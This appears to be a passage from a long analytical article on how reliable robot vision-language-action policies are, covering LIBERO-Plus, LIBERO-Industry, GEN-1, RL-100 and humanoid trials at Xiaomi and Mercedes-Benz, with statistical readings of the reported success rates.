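The success rates of OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA differ by two percentage points on the original tasks and by 55 when the main camera moves. Part of the difference between policies comes from a second camera on the robot's wrist, which moves with the gripper and keeps a similar view of the object wherever the main camera is. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera succeeded 16.8 percent of the time after a change to the main camera.

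The high scores for reworded instructions are misleading, because a policy that ignores its instructions isn't affected by changes in their wording. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its performance on the Object suite hardly changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the policies tended to carry out the original task anyway.

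Fei and colleagues also applied changes in pairs, with 2,000 trials for each pair. OpenVLA-OFT did worse than if the two changes had acted independently. Tests of one change at a time will therefore tend to overestimate how well a robot performs when several things change at once, as they do on real production lines.

Some of this weakness comes from narrow training data. The team generated more than 20,000 additional demonstrations with varied scenes and trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its success rate on the full LIBERO-Plus benchmark of 10,030 test tasks rose from 67.9 to 79.5 percent. It rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent under camera changes, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent under changes to the robot's starting pose.

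A year later, newer policies do much better. ABot-M0 succeeded on 8,027 of the 10,030 tasks, or 80 percent, with no training beyond the original LIBERO. *ΔWAM* reports 87.8 percent overall and 96.2 percent under changes to the starting pose, compared with 31.9 percent for OpenVLA-OFT. Changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of the objects are still hard. ΔWAM's overall failure rate of 12.2 percent is 122,000 ppm, although the benchmark's mix of changes is much harsher than most robots would meet.

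Small differences between these scores should be read with care because papers do not all run the same test. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) uses a 15 percent sample of LIBERO-Plus, with one rollout on each of 1,506 tasks. Near 80 percent, the margin of error is about two points either way, as large as the 2.1-point lead that *ΔWAM* reports over π0.5 on its own test. It helps to compare policies on identical tasks. In one such comparison, the paper's method succeeded on 71 camera-change tasks that the baseline failed, and the reverse happened on nine.

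### LIBERO-Industry

None of these tests includes a moving part or a deadline set by one. *LIBERO-Industry* (Sung, Duan and colleagues, 2026) adds both, with 216 tasks in three suites of 72. In the unloading suite, the robot takes workpieces from a moving conveyor and puts them in a stationary fixture. In the loading suite, it moves them from a stationary plate to a carrier that stops briefly and moves on. In the transfer suite, both the source and the destination move. The benchmark uses 180 tasks for training and 36 for testing.

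The conveyors run at roughly 3, 5 or 8 centimetres per second, and workpieces arrive every four to six seconds. Moving carriers pause for 1.5 to 2.5 seconds at each stop. In an unloading task at the middle difficulty level and 5 centimetres per second, the robot has 24 seconds to place three workpieces. The workpieces include cosmetics bottles, toy vehicles and computer mice.

At the first level of difficulty, the robot puts the workpieces on a broad tray, at the second into grooves sized for each object, and at the third into recesses cut to its shape. All three fixtures leave a margin of one centimetre, which is tight for a VLA but more than a hundred times the 75-micrometre tolerance in the placement example above. The simulator locks a workpiece into a moving slot once the two are well enough aligned, so the policy avoids some of the jamming and slipping that a real slot could cause.

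A rollout succeeds only if every workpiece is in its proper place when time runs out, including any that were already there at the start. If the carrier moves, the workpieces must also travel with it. This is stricter than the original LIBERO test, which ends a rollout as soon as the task succeeds.

Sung and colleagues tested five published policies that their developers had fine-tuned on the original LIBERO. Each policy had 360 rollouts, ten on each of the 36 test tasks. No policy completed a task, so the paper also reports two partial scores, the share of workpieces the robot successfully transferred and the share of all workpieces in their proper place at the end.

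| Policy | Tasks completed | Workpieces transferred | Workpieces in place at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0 of 360 | 0.4% | 12.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0 of 360 | 0.0% | 11.2% |
| UniVLA | 0 of 360 | 0.0% | 12.2% |
| X-VLA | 0 of 360 | 0.0% | 11.9% |
| Cosmos Policy | 0 of 360 | 0.0% | 11.8% |
| State of the scene at the start | – | – | 12.3% |

In the last column, four of the five policies scored lower than a robot that never moved would have. Such a robot would have scored 12.3 percent (bottom row) because some workpieces were already in place when the rollouts began. The 0.4 percent for π0.5 is about four successful transfers out of 990.

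### What the zeros measure

The five policies had learned from demonstrations in which objects stay still until the robot moves them, and none had been trained on a conveyor. Sung and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of transfer from one benchmark to another. The zeros are strong evidence that skill on LIBERO does not carry over to these tasks unaided, but weak evidence about whether a VLA can learn such work. The most direct way to find out would be to train a policy on the 180 training tasks and test it on the 36 test tasks in simulation, but Sung and colleagues do not report that result.

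A test cannot rank policies if they all score zero or all score 98 percent. A policy with no successes in 360 independent rollouts could still have a true success rate of up to about 0.8 percent. One policy might be ten times as likely as another to complete a task, and their scores would probably look the same.

The researchers therefore also tested π0.5 in stages that led up to the hard tasks. They began with ten original LIBERO tasks, where it succeeded in 97.0 percent of 200 rollouts. They then added an industrial background, removed a visual landmark, replaced the plate with industrial trays, introduced a conveyor and time limits, and finally raised the number of objects from one to three. Each stage kept the earlier changes and had 200 or 240 rollouts.

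With the conveyor and only one object to move, π0.5 still succeeded 43.8 percent of the time. Success fell to 2.1 percent when the task grew to several objects, and to zero at the last stage. Compounding explains some of that fall, since three independent transfers at 43.8 percent would all succeed only 8.4 percent of the time. But the share of individual objects transferred also dropped, to 18.1 percent and then 11.5 percent, so each transfer had become harder. At the last stage, 202 of the 240 rollouts failed before the robot reached an object. Sung and colleagues acknowledge that neighbouring stages sometimes differ in more than one way, so the experiment does not isolate the cause of the collapse.

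The zeros are less alarming than they look, because a policy with no conveyor training could handle a single moving workpiece 43.8 percent of the time, at least in simulation. It failed mainly when it had to do so repeatedly under time pressure.

Sung and colleagues then retrained π0.5 in two versions and tested both on a real arm. Both versions learned from the same 95 demonstrations on the physical robot. One also learned from 1,724 simulated demonstrations of original LIBERO tasks, and the other from 1,412 simulated demonstrations of LIBERO-Industry tasks. The robot had to take three toys, one at a time, from a moving conveyor and put them on a tray, the easiest kind of fixture. Each version had 24 trials at each of two speeds, or 72 planned placements per speed.

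At 3 centimetres per second, the version trained on industrial data made 25 of 72 placements and the other version made 19, a difference that could be due to chance. At 5 centimetres per second, the counts were 17 and 3, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The industrial version also did better in all five tests with changed lighting, objects, camera or table. When the camera changed, it made 34.7 percent of placements and the other version made none. Some of the advantage may come from the size of the industrial dataset, which had about twice as many frames as the LIBERO one.

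The comparison suggests that training on conditions closer to the job helps, but the better version still missed about two-thirds of placements at the lower speed. A production engineer would not install it. However, 95 physical demonstrations is a small amount of data for such a task, and these results do not show how much further training would improve performance.

### What a benchmark score estimates

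A benchmark score estimates how often a policy succeeds when conditions vary in the way the benchmark's designers chose. If the conditions fall into separate kinds, the score is a weighted average:

overall success rate = sum over all kinds of (share of rollouts under that kind × success rate under that kind)

OpenVLA-OFT scores 97.1 percent on LIBERO and 69.6 percent on LIBERO-Plus. Both figures are correct, but they cover different mixes of conditions. Nearly all of LIBERO's tests use scenes that resemble the training data. LIBERO-Plus spreads its tests over seven kinds of change, and Fei and colleagues selected and balanced its tasks using what they had learned about the policies' weaknesses. A factory would have its own mix of conditions, which nobody knows until someone measures how often the lighting changes, a camera moves or a carton arrives damaged.

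A ppm figure depends heavily on how often each condition occurs. Suppose a policy never fails under normal conditions but fails 40 percent of the time when its camera is out of place, roughly as OpenVLA-OFT did. Its failure rate is 400 ppm if the camera is out of place for one unit in 1,000, and 40,000 ppm if it is out of place for one unit in ten. The policy's success rate under camera changes may also differ between the benchmark and a factory, because some of the LIBERO-Plus changes are much larger than a knock from a passing trolley would cause.

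A robot's success rate in a factory could differ from both its 98 percent score on LIBERO and its score of zero after conditions change. A factory can make its conditions more like the benchmark's by bolting down the camera, returning the arm to the same starting pose before each cycle and controlling the lighting, as integrators have done for decades. Tests under changed conditions are most informative about the parts of the job that nobody can hold constant.

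Researchers have responded to saturation with harder tests that separate training from testing. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* argues that a high score in the same simulator that supplied the training data may show only that the policy memorised the setup. On NVIDIA's RoboLab benchmark, π0 scores between 0.5 and 6.4 percent depending on the group of tasks, while the policy three places above it scores between 15.0 and 26.7 percent. NVIDIA says the ranking closely matches that of *RoboArena* (2025), which evaluates policies on real robots at many sites. A simulated test can therefore rank policies correctly even if its percentages are not reliable forecasts.

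Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid. A model practises each of ten tasks for five episodes and may keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts the tasks in scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details, so memorising a movement helps little.

### How fast the scores are rising

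Every score above describes policies at one moment, and the best policies are improving quickly. Playground, which offers to evaluate robot models, tracks them in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (November 23, 2026). Its Robot Intelligence Index gives each policy a single rating based on how it compares with others on the same benchmarks.

A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark:

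odds = 10^(difference in rating / 400)

GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI language model that controls robots by writing code, has a rating of 2051. π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024, is rated about 1250. The gap of about 800 points gives Astra odds of about 100 to 1 of beating π0. The leading policy's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months for two years, and since September they have doubled about every five weeks.

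The index also includes a measure closer to a success rate. In August 2026, the best policy succeeded at least 80 percent of the time on a quarter of the tasks in five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025. By November, the best policy did so on 43 percent. Progress on this scale would make any conclusion about VLAs drawn from the 2025 tests out of date.

But an odds-based rating doesn't measure how often a policy fails. A policy that succeeds in 2 percent of rollouts outscores one that succeeds in 1 percent, just as a policy at 99 percent outscores one at 50 percent. The rating depends on which policy wins, so a policy that already beat every rival could cut its failures from 10,000 ppm to 10 ppm without changing its rating.

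The top language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark on real robots that forms part of the index. Its 90 percent failure rate is only a tenth lower than that of a policy that never succeeds. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model usage. Playground projects that at the pace since September, the top model would complete nine in ten tasks within a year, taking three minutes and costing $12 for each. At the slower two-year pace, it would complete about a quarter of the tasks.

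Those projections allow a rough estimate of how long a policy would take to reach factory reliability. Going from one success in ten to nine in ten multiplies the odds of success by 81, which is a little over six doublings, while going from one in ten to a failure rate of 10 ppm takes nearly 20. If the odds kept rising as Playground projects, a policy would reach 10 ppm in about three years at the faster pace and twelve and a half at the slower one. The faster pace is based on only three months of data. The estimate also assumes that rare failures will be as easy to eliminate as common ones, and even the 10,030 tasks of LIBERO-Plus are far too few to check that at 10 ppm.

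## Laboratory runs of 99 and 100 percent

A high score in simulation may not carry over to hardware, because a simulator resets its scene instantly and never wears out a gripper. But physical robots have now also scored at or near 100 percent. Generalist, a robotics company in California, reports an average success rate of 99 percent for its model GEN-1. *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 attempts across eight tasks.

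### GEN-1 and its unbroken runs

Generalist announced GEN-1 on April 2, 2026, according to The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026). The model first learned from more than half a million hours of human activity, which people recorded with low-cost wearable devices. This stage, known as pretraining, included no robot data. For each task, Generalist then trained the model on about one hour of data from the robot that would do the job.

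Generalist compared GEN-1 with its predecessor, GEN-0, and with a version that had no pretraining. For servicing robot vacuums, the success rates were 2 percent without pretraining, 50 for GEN-0 and 99 for GEN-1. For folding boxes they were 13, 81 and 99, and for packing phones 42, 62 and 99. The averages of 19, 64 and 99 match the announcement, so its headline seems to rest on these three tasks. Pretraining clearly helps a robot that has only an hour of its own data. It is harder to say how much of the increase from 64 to 99 comes from pretraining, because Generalist also added reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), human guidance and new techniques for running the model.

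The company also published videos of long runs without intervention, including one in which the robot puts car parts into kits for more than an hour. The table lists the five runs that have a count.

| Task | Completed in a row | Highest failure rate still compatible, if the length was preset | Chance that a 99 percent policy completes the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 3.4% | 42% |
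| Packing phones | 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 1.5% | 13% |
| Servicing robot vacuums | 200 | 1.5% | 13% |
| Packing blocks | 1,800 | 0.17% | 1 in 72 million |

The third column gives the highest failure rate consistent with each result at 95 percent confidence, using the zero-failure bound from the first section. That rate is about 1,700 ppm even for the 1,800 blocks, and 34,000 ppm for the T-shirts.

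### Picking the best run afterwards

Those bounds hold only if someone fixed the length of each run before it started and would have published the result either way. Generalist does not say how it chose the runs or how many others it made. A video of a robot folding 200 boxes in a row doesn't rule out failures in unpublished sessions.

Suppose a team films ten sessions of 200 boxes and publishes a clean one. A 99 percent policy would give them at least one to choose from about three times in four. The team could also let the robot run and wait for a long streak. If the policy succeeds with probability p, the average number of attempts until it first completes k in a row is:

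(1 − p^k) / ((1 − p) × p^k)

A policy that succeeds 99 percent of the time needs about 650 attempts on average to produce a streak of 200 successes. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, so that would take a little over two hours. A 98 percent policy needs about 2,800 attempts, or a bit more than nine hours. A streak of 200 picked out of a day's work therefore can't distinguish a robot that fails 10,000 times per million from one that fails 20,000 times.

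The longest run is much stronger evidence. A policy with a 99 percent success rate would need about seven billion attempts to pack 1,800 blocks in a row, and one with a 99.8 percent rate would need about 18,000. Even if the run was chosen because it was the best streak, the true success rate on blocks is almost certainly well above 99 percent, but blocks are probably the easiest objects on the list.

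The published success rates do not quite match the published runs. If the policies for phones, boxes and vacuums each succeeded exactly 99 percent of the time, all three would complete their runs on the first try only about once in 150 cases. Either the policies were better than 99 percent (the company writes "99%+" in places), or the runs were not first tries. The company has not disclosed the number of trials behind each 99 percent figure, which would settle the question.

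The reported results are also selected by task. Generalist says that not every task it attempted reached 99 percent. In the newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2*, the writer wonders whether the company reaches that level on 99 percent of such tasks or closer to 50 percent. A factory buying the system for a new job would want to know that share more than the average success rate on the tasks that reached 99 percent, since its own job may be one that falls short.

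A run without intervention may contain defects, such as badly folded T-shirts. The company doesn't publish a completion test for any of the six tasks and notes that the definition of success depends on the task and the user.

### A thousand successes in RL-100

Lei and colleagues give counts for each task and stage of training, so their result is easier to assess. Their robots push a T-shaped block into a slot with 3 millimetres to spare on each side, bowl a small curling stone at six pins, pour nuts from a cup, unscrew a nut, fold a crumpled towel, load half an orange into a juicer, remove the squeezed orange and fold a cardboard box. A person judges success in every task except pushing the block.

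The team tested two versions of each policy. Both turn random numbers into a movement, the slower version in ten steps and the faster one in a single step. The slower version succeeded in all 450 attempts and the faster one in all 550.

| Task | After imitation | After practice on stored attempts | Final clean trials, both versions | Highest failure rate still compatible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block into slot | 64% | 90% | 100 | 3.0% |
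| Bowling | 80% | 88% | 100 | 3.0% |
| Pouring | 48% | 92% | 100 | 3.0% |
| Towel folding | 68% | 94% | 300 | 1.0% |
| Unscrewing | 70% | 94% | 100 | 3.0% |
| Loading the orange | 88% | 94% | 150 | 2.0% |
| Removing the orange | 76% | 86% | 50 | 5.8% |
| Box folding | 48% | 96% | 100 | 3.0% |

Thirteen of the fifteen final tests have exactly 50 trials, which looks like a preset number. That makes them better evidence than a streak when we don't know how it was chosen. The last column is still slightly too favorable, because it pools two versions that may fail at different rates.

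Pooling all eight tasks is more misleading. A thousand trials without a failure would put the failure rate below 0.3 percent, but only for a robot that does these tasks in the same proportions, and nearly a third of the trials involved towels. If the policy for removing the orange failed 4 percent of the time and the others never failed, all thousand trials would still succeed 13 percent of the time. A factory that needed only that task would see a failure rate of 40,000 ppm.

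Removing the orange is also the task with the least evidence. The fruit is slippery and sits in a tight space, and the slower version already made abrupt jumps between pushing and grasping. Lei and colleagues expected the faster version to be worse, so for safety they did not test it on this task. The result of 100 percent on eight tasks therefore applies only to the slower version.

Success rates fell when conditions changed. Without retraining, the policies averaged 90 percent over six variations: 100 percent for a block or stone on a different surface, 90 percent for pouring water instead of nuts, and 80 percent for a towel of an unfamiliar shape or a table cluttered with other objects. Success fell to 60 percent with a new container for pouring, even after extra training. The policies averaged 96 percent when people pulled at the towel or pushed the block mid-task. These are good results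 by the standards of the LIBERO tests, but the policy that never failed in 50 standard trials failed in one of every five or ten after some single changes.

The best evidence from outside the laboratory is a public demonstration in a shopping mall, where the juicing robot served passers-by for about seven hours without a failure. A recorded movement pressed the lever, and the learned policies handled the fruit. The team had not trained the robot in the mall. The paper does not give the number of juices, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate per attempt. If failures occur at a constant rate, the mean time between them is probably more than 2 hours and 20 minutes, a lower bound only slightly above the mean time for the 99 percent robot in the first section. The demonstration was also short compared with runs on live production lines, such as the 64,828 tasks that the robot maker AGIBOT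 reports from tablet production.

### Why imitation levels off

Before reinforcement learning, the RL-100 policies copied human demonstrations and succeeded 67.8 percent of the time on average (45.3 percent when they worked from ordinary images instead of 3D points). Humanoid, a company that builds humanoid robots for factories and warehouses, reports similar starting figures in *KinetIQ Ascend*, its 2026 account of training. Both teams argue that more copying would not have brought success rates close to 100 percent.

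Imitation learning trains a policy to match the demonstrator's movements, and the training objective doesn't measure whether the task succeeds. A 3-millimetre error in free air counts as much as one at the edge of the slot, where it jams the block. The policy also learns the demonstrator's habits. People who steer a robot remotely move slowly and cautiously because of the delay, and the robot learns to do the same.

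The demonstrations also cover too few situations, because skilled operators mostly show the robot tasks that are going well. When the policy makes a small mistake, the robot ends up in a position that no demonstrator visited, and its next movement is closer to a guess. Long tasks suffer most, because a crooked first fold spoils every later one. The imitation policies folded the box at most 48 percent of the time.

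Humanoid adds a subtler cause, causal confusion. A human operator remembers what happened a minute ago and may see the scene from a better angle. If the reason for a movement is invisible to the policy, it may learn to associate the movement with something else that happened to be in view. Such a policy looks perfect in familiar scenes but fails when the two no longer occur together. The LIBERO policies that reached for a missing bottle may have had a related fault.

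### What practice adds

Reinforcement learning uses the outcome of each attempt as a training signal. In RL-100, an attempt earns a reward of 1 when a person presses a key to mark the task as finished, and 0 if it times out. Failed attempts are useless as demonstrations, but in reinforcement learning the robot can learn from them which movements to make less often.

One mark at the end of an attempt doesn't say which of several hundred movements was to blame. So the program also trains a critic, a second network that estimates how well things will turn out from any given situation. With rewards of 1 and 0, and leaving aside the small penalties for slow or jerky motion, that estimate is roughly the chance of success. The critic ranks actions by their advantage:

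advantage = (expected result after this action) − (expected result from this situation on average)

If the robot succeeds from some position 80 percent of the time, a push that raises its chances to 95 percent has an advantage of +0.15. A push that wedges the block and lowers its chances to 50 percent has an advantage of −0.30. Training makes the first push more likely and the second less likely.

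Large changes are dangerous, because the critic is unreliable about movements the robot has rarely tried. Lei and colleagues therefore use a clipped objective, a common safeguard from a method called proximal policy optimization. For each action, r is the new policy's probability of choosing it divided by the old policy's, A is the advantage, and ε is a small limit. The program maximises the smaller of two quantities:

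min( r × A , clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

If ε is 0.2, the policy gains nothing by making a good action more than 20 percent more likely in one update, or a bad one more than 20 percent less likely. While the policy trains on stored attempts, a learned model of the task also predicts how the updated policy would perform, and the program keeps the update only if the predicted result improves by at least 5 percent.

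The robot then tries the improved policy, adds the new attempts to the store and repeats the cycle. This stage raised the average success rate from 67.8 to 91.8 percent. A last, shorter stage, in which the robot learns from attempts it has just made, eliminated the remaining 33 failures in 400 trials. For each task, the team used about 126 demonstrations, 572 attempts in the stored-data stage and 403 in the last one, which took about 14 hours of robot and operator time.

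Practice also teaches the robot to recover from mistakes. Its own attempts include many mistakes that demonstrators seldom make, such as half-catching a towel or pushing a block to the wrong side. If the robot regrasps the towel and still finishes the task, the reward also reinforces the regrasp.

### KinetIQ Ascend

Humanoid applied the same idea to vision-language-action models on a two-armed robot, practising around the clock. The target is a success rate of 99.9 percent at human speed or better. The robot again receives a single reward for success, with small penalties for easily detected mistakes such as a bad grasp. The reward is worth less the later it comes, which encourages faster work. If the force at the robot's wrist crosses a safe limit, the arm stops, backs out along its recent path and ends the attempt, so the robot gradually learns to avoid hitting things.

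When the task was to pick a bottle from a cluttered tote and hand it to a person, about three days of practice raised the robot's success rate from 80 to 98 percent. When it was to lift a tote with both arms, four days raised the rate from 77.6 to 98.9 percent and more than doubled the pace, from 122 to 279 totes an hour. Failures fell tenfold on the first task and twentyfold on the second, but the failure rates were still 20,000 and 11,000 ppm.

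Reliability improved less on the third task, feeding steel bearing rings onto a conveyor. After five days, the share of successful picks had risen only from 60 to 67 percent, while output had risen 42 percent, to 412 rings an hour. Most of the increase in output came from running the robot at one and a half times its original speed. The robot misses a third of its picks but tries again by itself, and Humanoid saw no case in its evaluations that needed an operator.

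Humanoid also describes a run in which the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75 only because the surroundings had become easier. The company could tell because it had been giving about a tenth of the attempts to the old, frozen policy, whose scores rose just as much. It reports every gain against a baseline run at the same time. A laboratory that compares this week's policy with last week's score could mistake easier conditions for learning, or miss real progress if conditions became harder.

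Progress by practice slows down because a better robot has fewer failures to learn from. At 279 totes an hour, a robot that succeeds 99 percent of the time fails about once every 22 minutes. At 99.9 percent it fails once in 3.6 hours, and at a failure rate of 10 ppm, once in 15 days. Humanoid's answer is to let robots keep learning at customers' sites, counting each human rescue as a failure in training. A hundred robots at 10 ppm would together fail as often as one robot at 99.9 percent, so this would help a large fleet on a common task much more than a single cell with an unusual one.

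### The failures that remain

Generalist expects scale to bring much of the remaining improvement. It compares GEN-1 with early language models, which became good enough for a few paid uses before each larger successor added more, and it expects the next generation of its own model to master harder tasks. This optimism has some basis in arithmetic. The step from GEN-0 to GEN-1, five months apart, multiplied the odds of success by about 56. Two more steps of that size would take the failure rate from 1 percent to roughly 180 ppm and then to 3 ppm. But this projection rests on a rounded 99 percent from three tasks, and small changes in that figure would change the result greatly.

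Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, reports 59 percent average success on ten short tasks after a single demonstration of each, and 83 percent after ten small training steps on five minutes of data. Generalist presents this as an advance in generality and says it sees no plateau yet in how quickly its models adapt. The company had already conceded, in discussing GEN-1, that some tasks would need success rates above 99 percent to be useful.

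Others think the last failures are of a different kind from those that scale and demonstrations have removed. Humanoid says this of imitation, arguing that the final few percent "have to come from somewhere else". Lei and colleagues agree, and reserve their live practice for the rare errors that survive earlier training. O'Shei (2026), in *Skill count hides the reliability gap in robotics*, extends a similar argument to the whole field. He argues that a plant needs thousands of consecutive cycles at one station without an unhandled error, and that adding skills seldom helps achieve this. He offers no measurements, and the run of 1,800 blocks in a row is already some progress toward the thousands he calls for.

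Nieves's complaint about "golden samples" can be extended from imitation to practice. A robot can only learn from failures that happen while it practises. If the training cell never contains a bent carton or a badly lit tray, a week of practice there may remove every failure the cell can produce without removing those that occur in the factory. The RL-100 results fit this account, since failures returned at once when the towel's shape changed. One to three hours of retraining on a towel of different material restored 100 percent success, so such failures may be harder to find than to fix.

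Broad pretraining could still plausibly shorten the long tail without anyone listing the rare cases first. Humanoid's robot practised only on water bottles, yet its output rose 40 percent on snack cans and 13 percent on soft bags. GEN-1 recovers from situations outside its training data. When a washer slipped in its grip during the kitting task, it put the washer down and picked it up again, pushed it partly into the slot to shift its hold, or used the other hand. But Generalist warns that improvised behaviour can also be a liability. This matters particularly in a factory, because a robot that forces a washer against a slot could scratch it, and a test that checks only whether the washer ended up in the kit would count that as a success.

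The company Humanoid rejects the idea that robots that practise face a barrier to full reliability. Its simulated robots now reach 100 percent, and success on the real machine has so far risen along the same curve. The company concludes that full reliability needs more robot time and computing power but no new methods. At 98 or 99 percent, however, most failures are probably still common ones, so that part of the curve would look the same with or without a barrier. The simulated robots reach 100 percent in a simulation that includes rare faults, such as a cracked tote handle, only if somebody has modelled them.

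## Trials on car production lines

A running car line produces rare faults without anyone having to model them. BMW, Xiaomi and Mercedes-Benz have all tried humanoid robots on such lines, and all three trials ended in favourable announcements. Xiaomi published success rates and a cycle time. The partners in the Mercedes-Benz trial published one percentage, and BMW's robot supplier published hours and part counts but no success rate.

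### Xiaomi's nut station

In March 2026, Xiaomi brought a humanoid robot into its own car factory to load self-tapping nuts, which cut their own thread, for both sides of die-cast parts. The fullest account, 量子位's *人形机器人开始拼真活，光跑跳翻跟头的路子走不远了* (2026), is an openly admiring article from a Chinese technology outlet. It reports that the robot kept up with the line's 76-second takt for three hours and succeeded on both sides 90 percent of the time. TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) gives the March figure as 90.2 percent. By mid-July, after four months of changes, the rate was 98 percent, one percentage point below that of human workers.

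The examples in the first section used the same takt, which allows about 379 cycles in an eight-hour shift.

| Who did the work | Success rate | Failures per shift | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, March | 90.2% | 37 | 13 minutes |
| Robot, July | 98% | 8 | 63 minutes |
| People | 99% | 4 | 2 hours 7 minutes |

Three hours at that pace is 142 cycles, so the March figure probably represents about 14 failures. A sample that small is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 6 to 16 percent, or 23 to 60 failures per shift. The improvement since then is probably real, because a drop from 14 failures to three would be unlikely to happen by chance even if the July run was no longer than the March one. The remaining gap to human workers is much harder to measure. Reliably distinguishing a 98 percent success rate from 99 percent takes about 2,300 cycles of each,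 or six full shifts, and Xiaomi announced its figures without giving the number of cycles.

The rate covers both sides of the part. If a cycle counts as a success only when both sides are right, and the two sides fail independently, each side succeeded about 95 percent of the time in March and 99 percent in July. Reporting the rate per side would have made the March result look much better.

The human figure of 99 percent may not measure the same thing as the robot's. *小米人形机器人深入汽车工厂「实习」，柔性工件长时作业成功率逼近人工水平* (钟, 2026) describes it as the pass rate for manual work. A pass rate normally comes from checking finished work, so it doesn't count the times a worker fumbles a nut and picks up another. If the robot's failures include fumbles of this kind, the real gap is smaller than one percentage point. A 99 percent pass rate also means that people at this station produce faulty work at 10,000 ppm,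 so the factory must already have some way to find and repair it. A robot could work at such a station long before it reached 10 ppm, provided the same checks caught its mistakes.

None of these accounts breaks down the March failures by type. 钟 attributes the improvement in general terms to better perception, control and decision-making, developed with data from the running line. The robot now locates parts more precisely and adjusts its grip better, which suggests that misjudged positions and bad grasps caused many of the early failures. How quickly the rate can improve further depends largely on whether the remaining 2 percent are the same errors in smaller numbers or rarer ones.

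### Eight hours with soft panels

In July Xiaomi also announced two new jobs for the robot, each with a 90 percent success rate. In one, the robot folds empty parts bins for return. In the other, it takes long, soft plastic side panels for the centre console out of a bin, turns round and slides them into narrow slots in a rack, sorted for the assembly line. The panels bend and slip in the hand, and they catch on the edge of the slot if they are slightly misaligned.

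Xiaomi handles the jams with a control strategy that 辛 (2026), in *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单*, calls active compliance. When a panel will not go in, the robot senses the resistance, changes its posture slightly and tries again. It also shifts the panel within its hand before inserting it, and steadies itself with a hand on the rim of the bin when it leans in for a distant panel. 量子位 says conventional arms, by contrast, stop with an error until somebody resets them, but placement machines routinely retry failed picks. Those retries are easier than using force sensing to fit a floppy part into a slot.

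An uncut video in July showed 15 minutes of this job, and by early November the evidence covered a whole shift. Two humanoids sorted panels side by side for eight hours, stopping only to charge. When one ran low on power, it walked to the charger and the other took over its work. A small wheeled robot picked up parts that the humanoids dropped, and driverless carts brought full bins when the factory's production system signalled them. A safety attendant stood by throughout and never had to step in.

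Eight hours without an intervention shows only that the mean time between interventions is more than about 2 hours and 40 minutes, at 95 percent confidence. That bound applies to the two robots and their wheeled helper together, since a single humanoid would have left the station unattended whenever it charged.

量子位 gives neither the number of panels nor a success rate for the shift, and the published video runs at 10 to 100 times normal speed, which makes errors hard to count. As a rough estimate, if the robots handled a panel every 76 seconds (the pace of the nut station, as the report doesn't give this one's) and still failed on one in ten, as in July, they would have had about 38 failures to clear without help. To get through a shift like that even half the time, they would have to recover from 98 percent of their failures. Either the recovery works very well or the first-attempt success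 rate has risen considerably since July.

The absence of interventions also doesn't show that the panels were in the right order, which is the purpose of the job, because a panel that slides smoothly into the wrong slot doesn't require intervention. An assembly worker would find the mistake later at the car, or fit the panel without noticing if the two variants looked alike.

Xiaomi trained and tested its robots in the same plant. 量子位 considers this the company's great advantage, because a car maker that lends a station to an outside robot firm is unlikely to share its production data as well. The argument is plausible, but using the same plant for both also limits how far the results apply to other factories. The policy learned from months of data on one line, and the bins, racks and lighting would be different elsewhere.

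### The 96 percent at Mercedes-Benz

Outside robot firms ran the trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. On November 10, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest VLA as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. In the trial, the model controlled Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik. The robot took metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line would need them, a job known as kitting. A second model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. DeepMind reports a success rate of 96 percent.

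凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes the trial as a proof of concept and notes that DeepMind did not disclose its length, the number of attempts or the takt time. Monitor's *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele* (2026) adds that Google did not say how many parts the robots sorted or how often people had to help them, and published no comparison with human workers.

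Each gap changes what the 96 percent could mean:

- **Attempts.** If the figure stands for 24 successes in 25 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as 18 percent. If it stands for 480 in 500, the failure rate is probably below 6 percent.
- **Pace.** At one bracket every 76 seconds, a 4 percent failure rate is 15 failures in an eight-hour shift. At one every 20 seconds it is 58.
- **Unit.** If the 96 percent is per bracket, a container of ten comes out right only 66 percent of the time. If it is per container of ten, the robot gets about 99.6 percent of brackets right. The failure rate per bracket differs tenfold between these readings, from 40,000 ppm to about 4,000.
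- **Help.** A failure that the robot corrected may count as a success, and so may one that a person corrected.

宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, reports a statement by Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, that a few weeks of further training on the task had improved performance markedly, and that it fell only slightly when the robots moved from the test cell to the real production line. Neither of the other two companies' accounts comments on that move. The result would be encouraging, given how badly policies did when researchers rearranged the simulated scenes in LIBERO. But Cardenas gave no figures, and a slight fall in the success rate can mean a large rise in failures. Going from 98 percent to 96 doubles the number of failures, while going from 96.5 to 96 adds about a seventh.

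### Laboratory figures for the same robot

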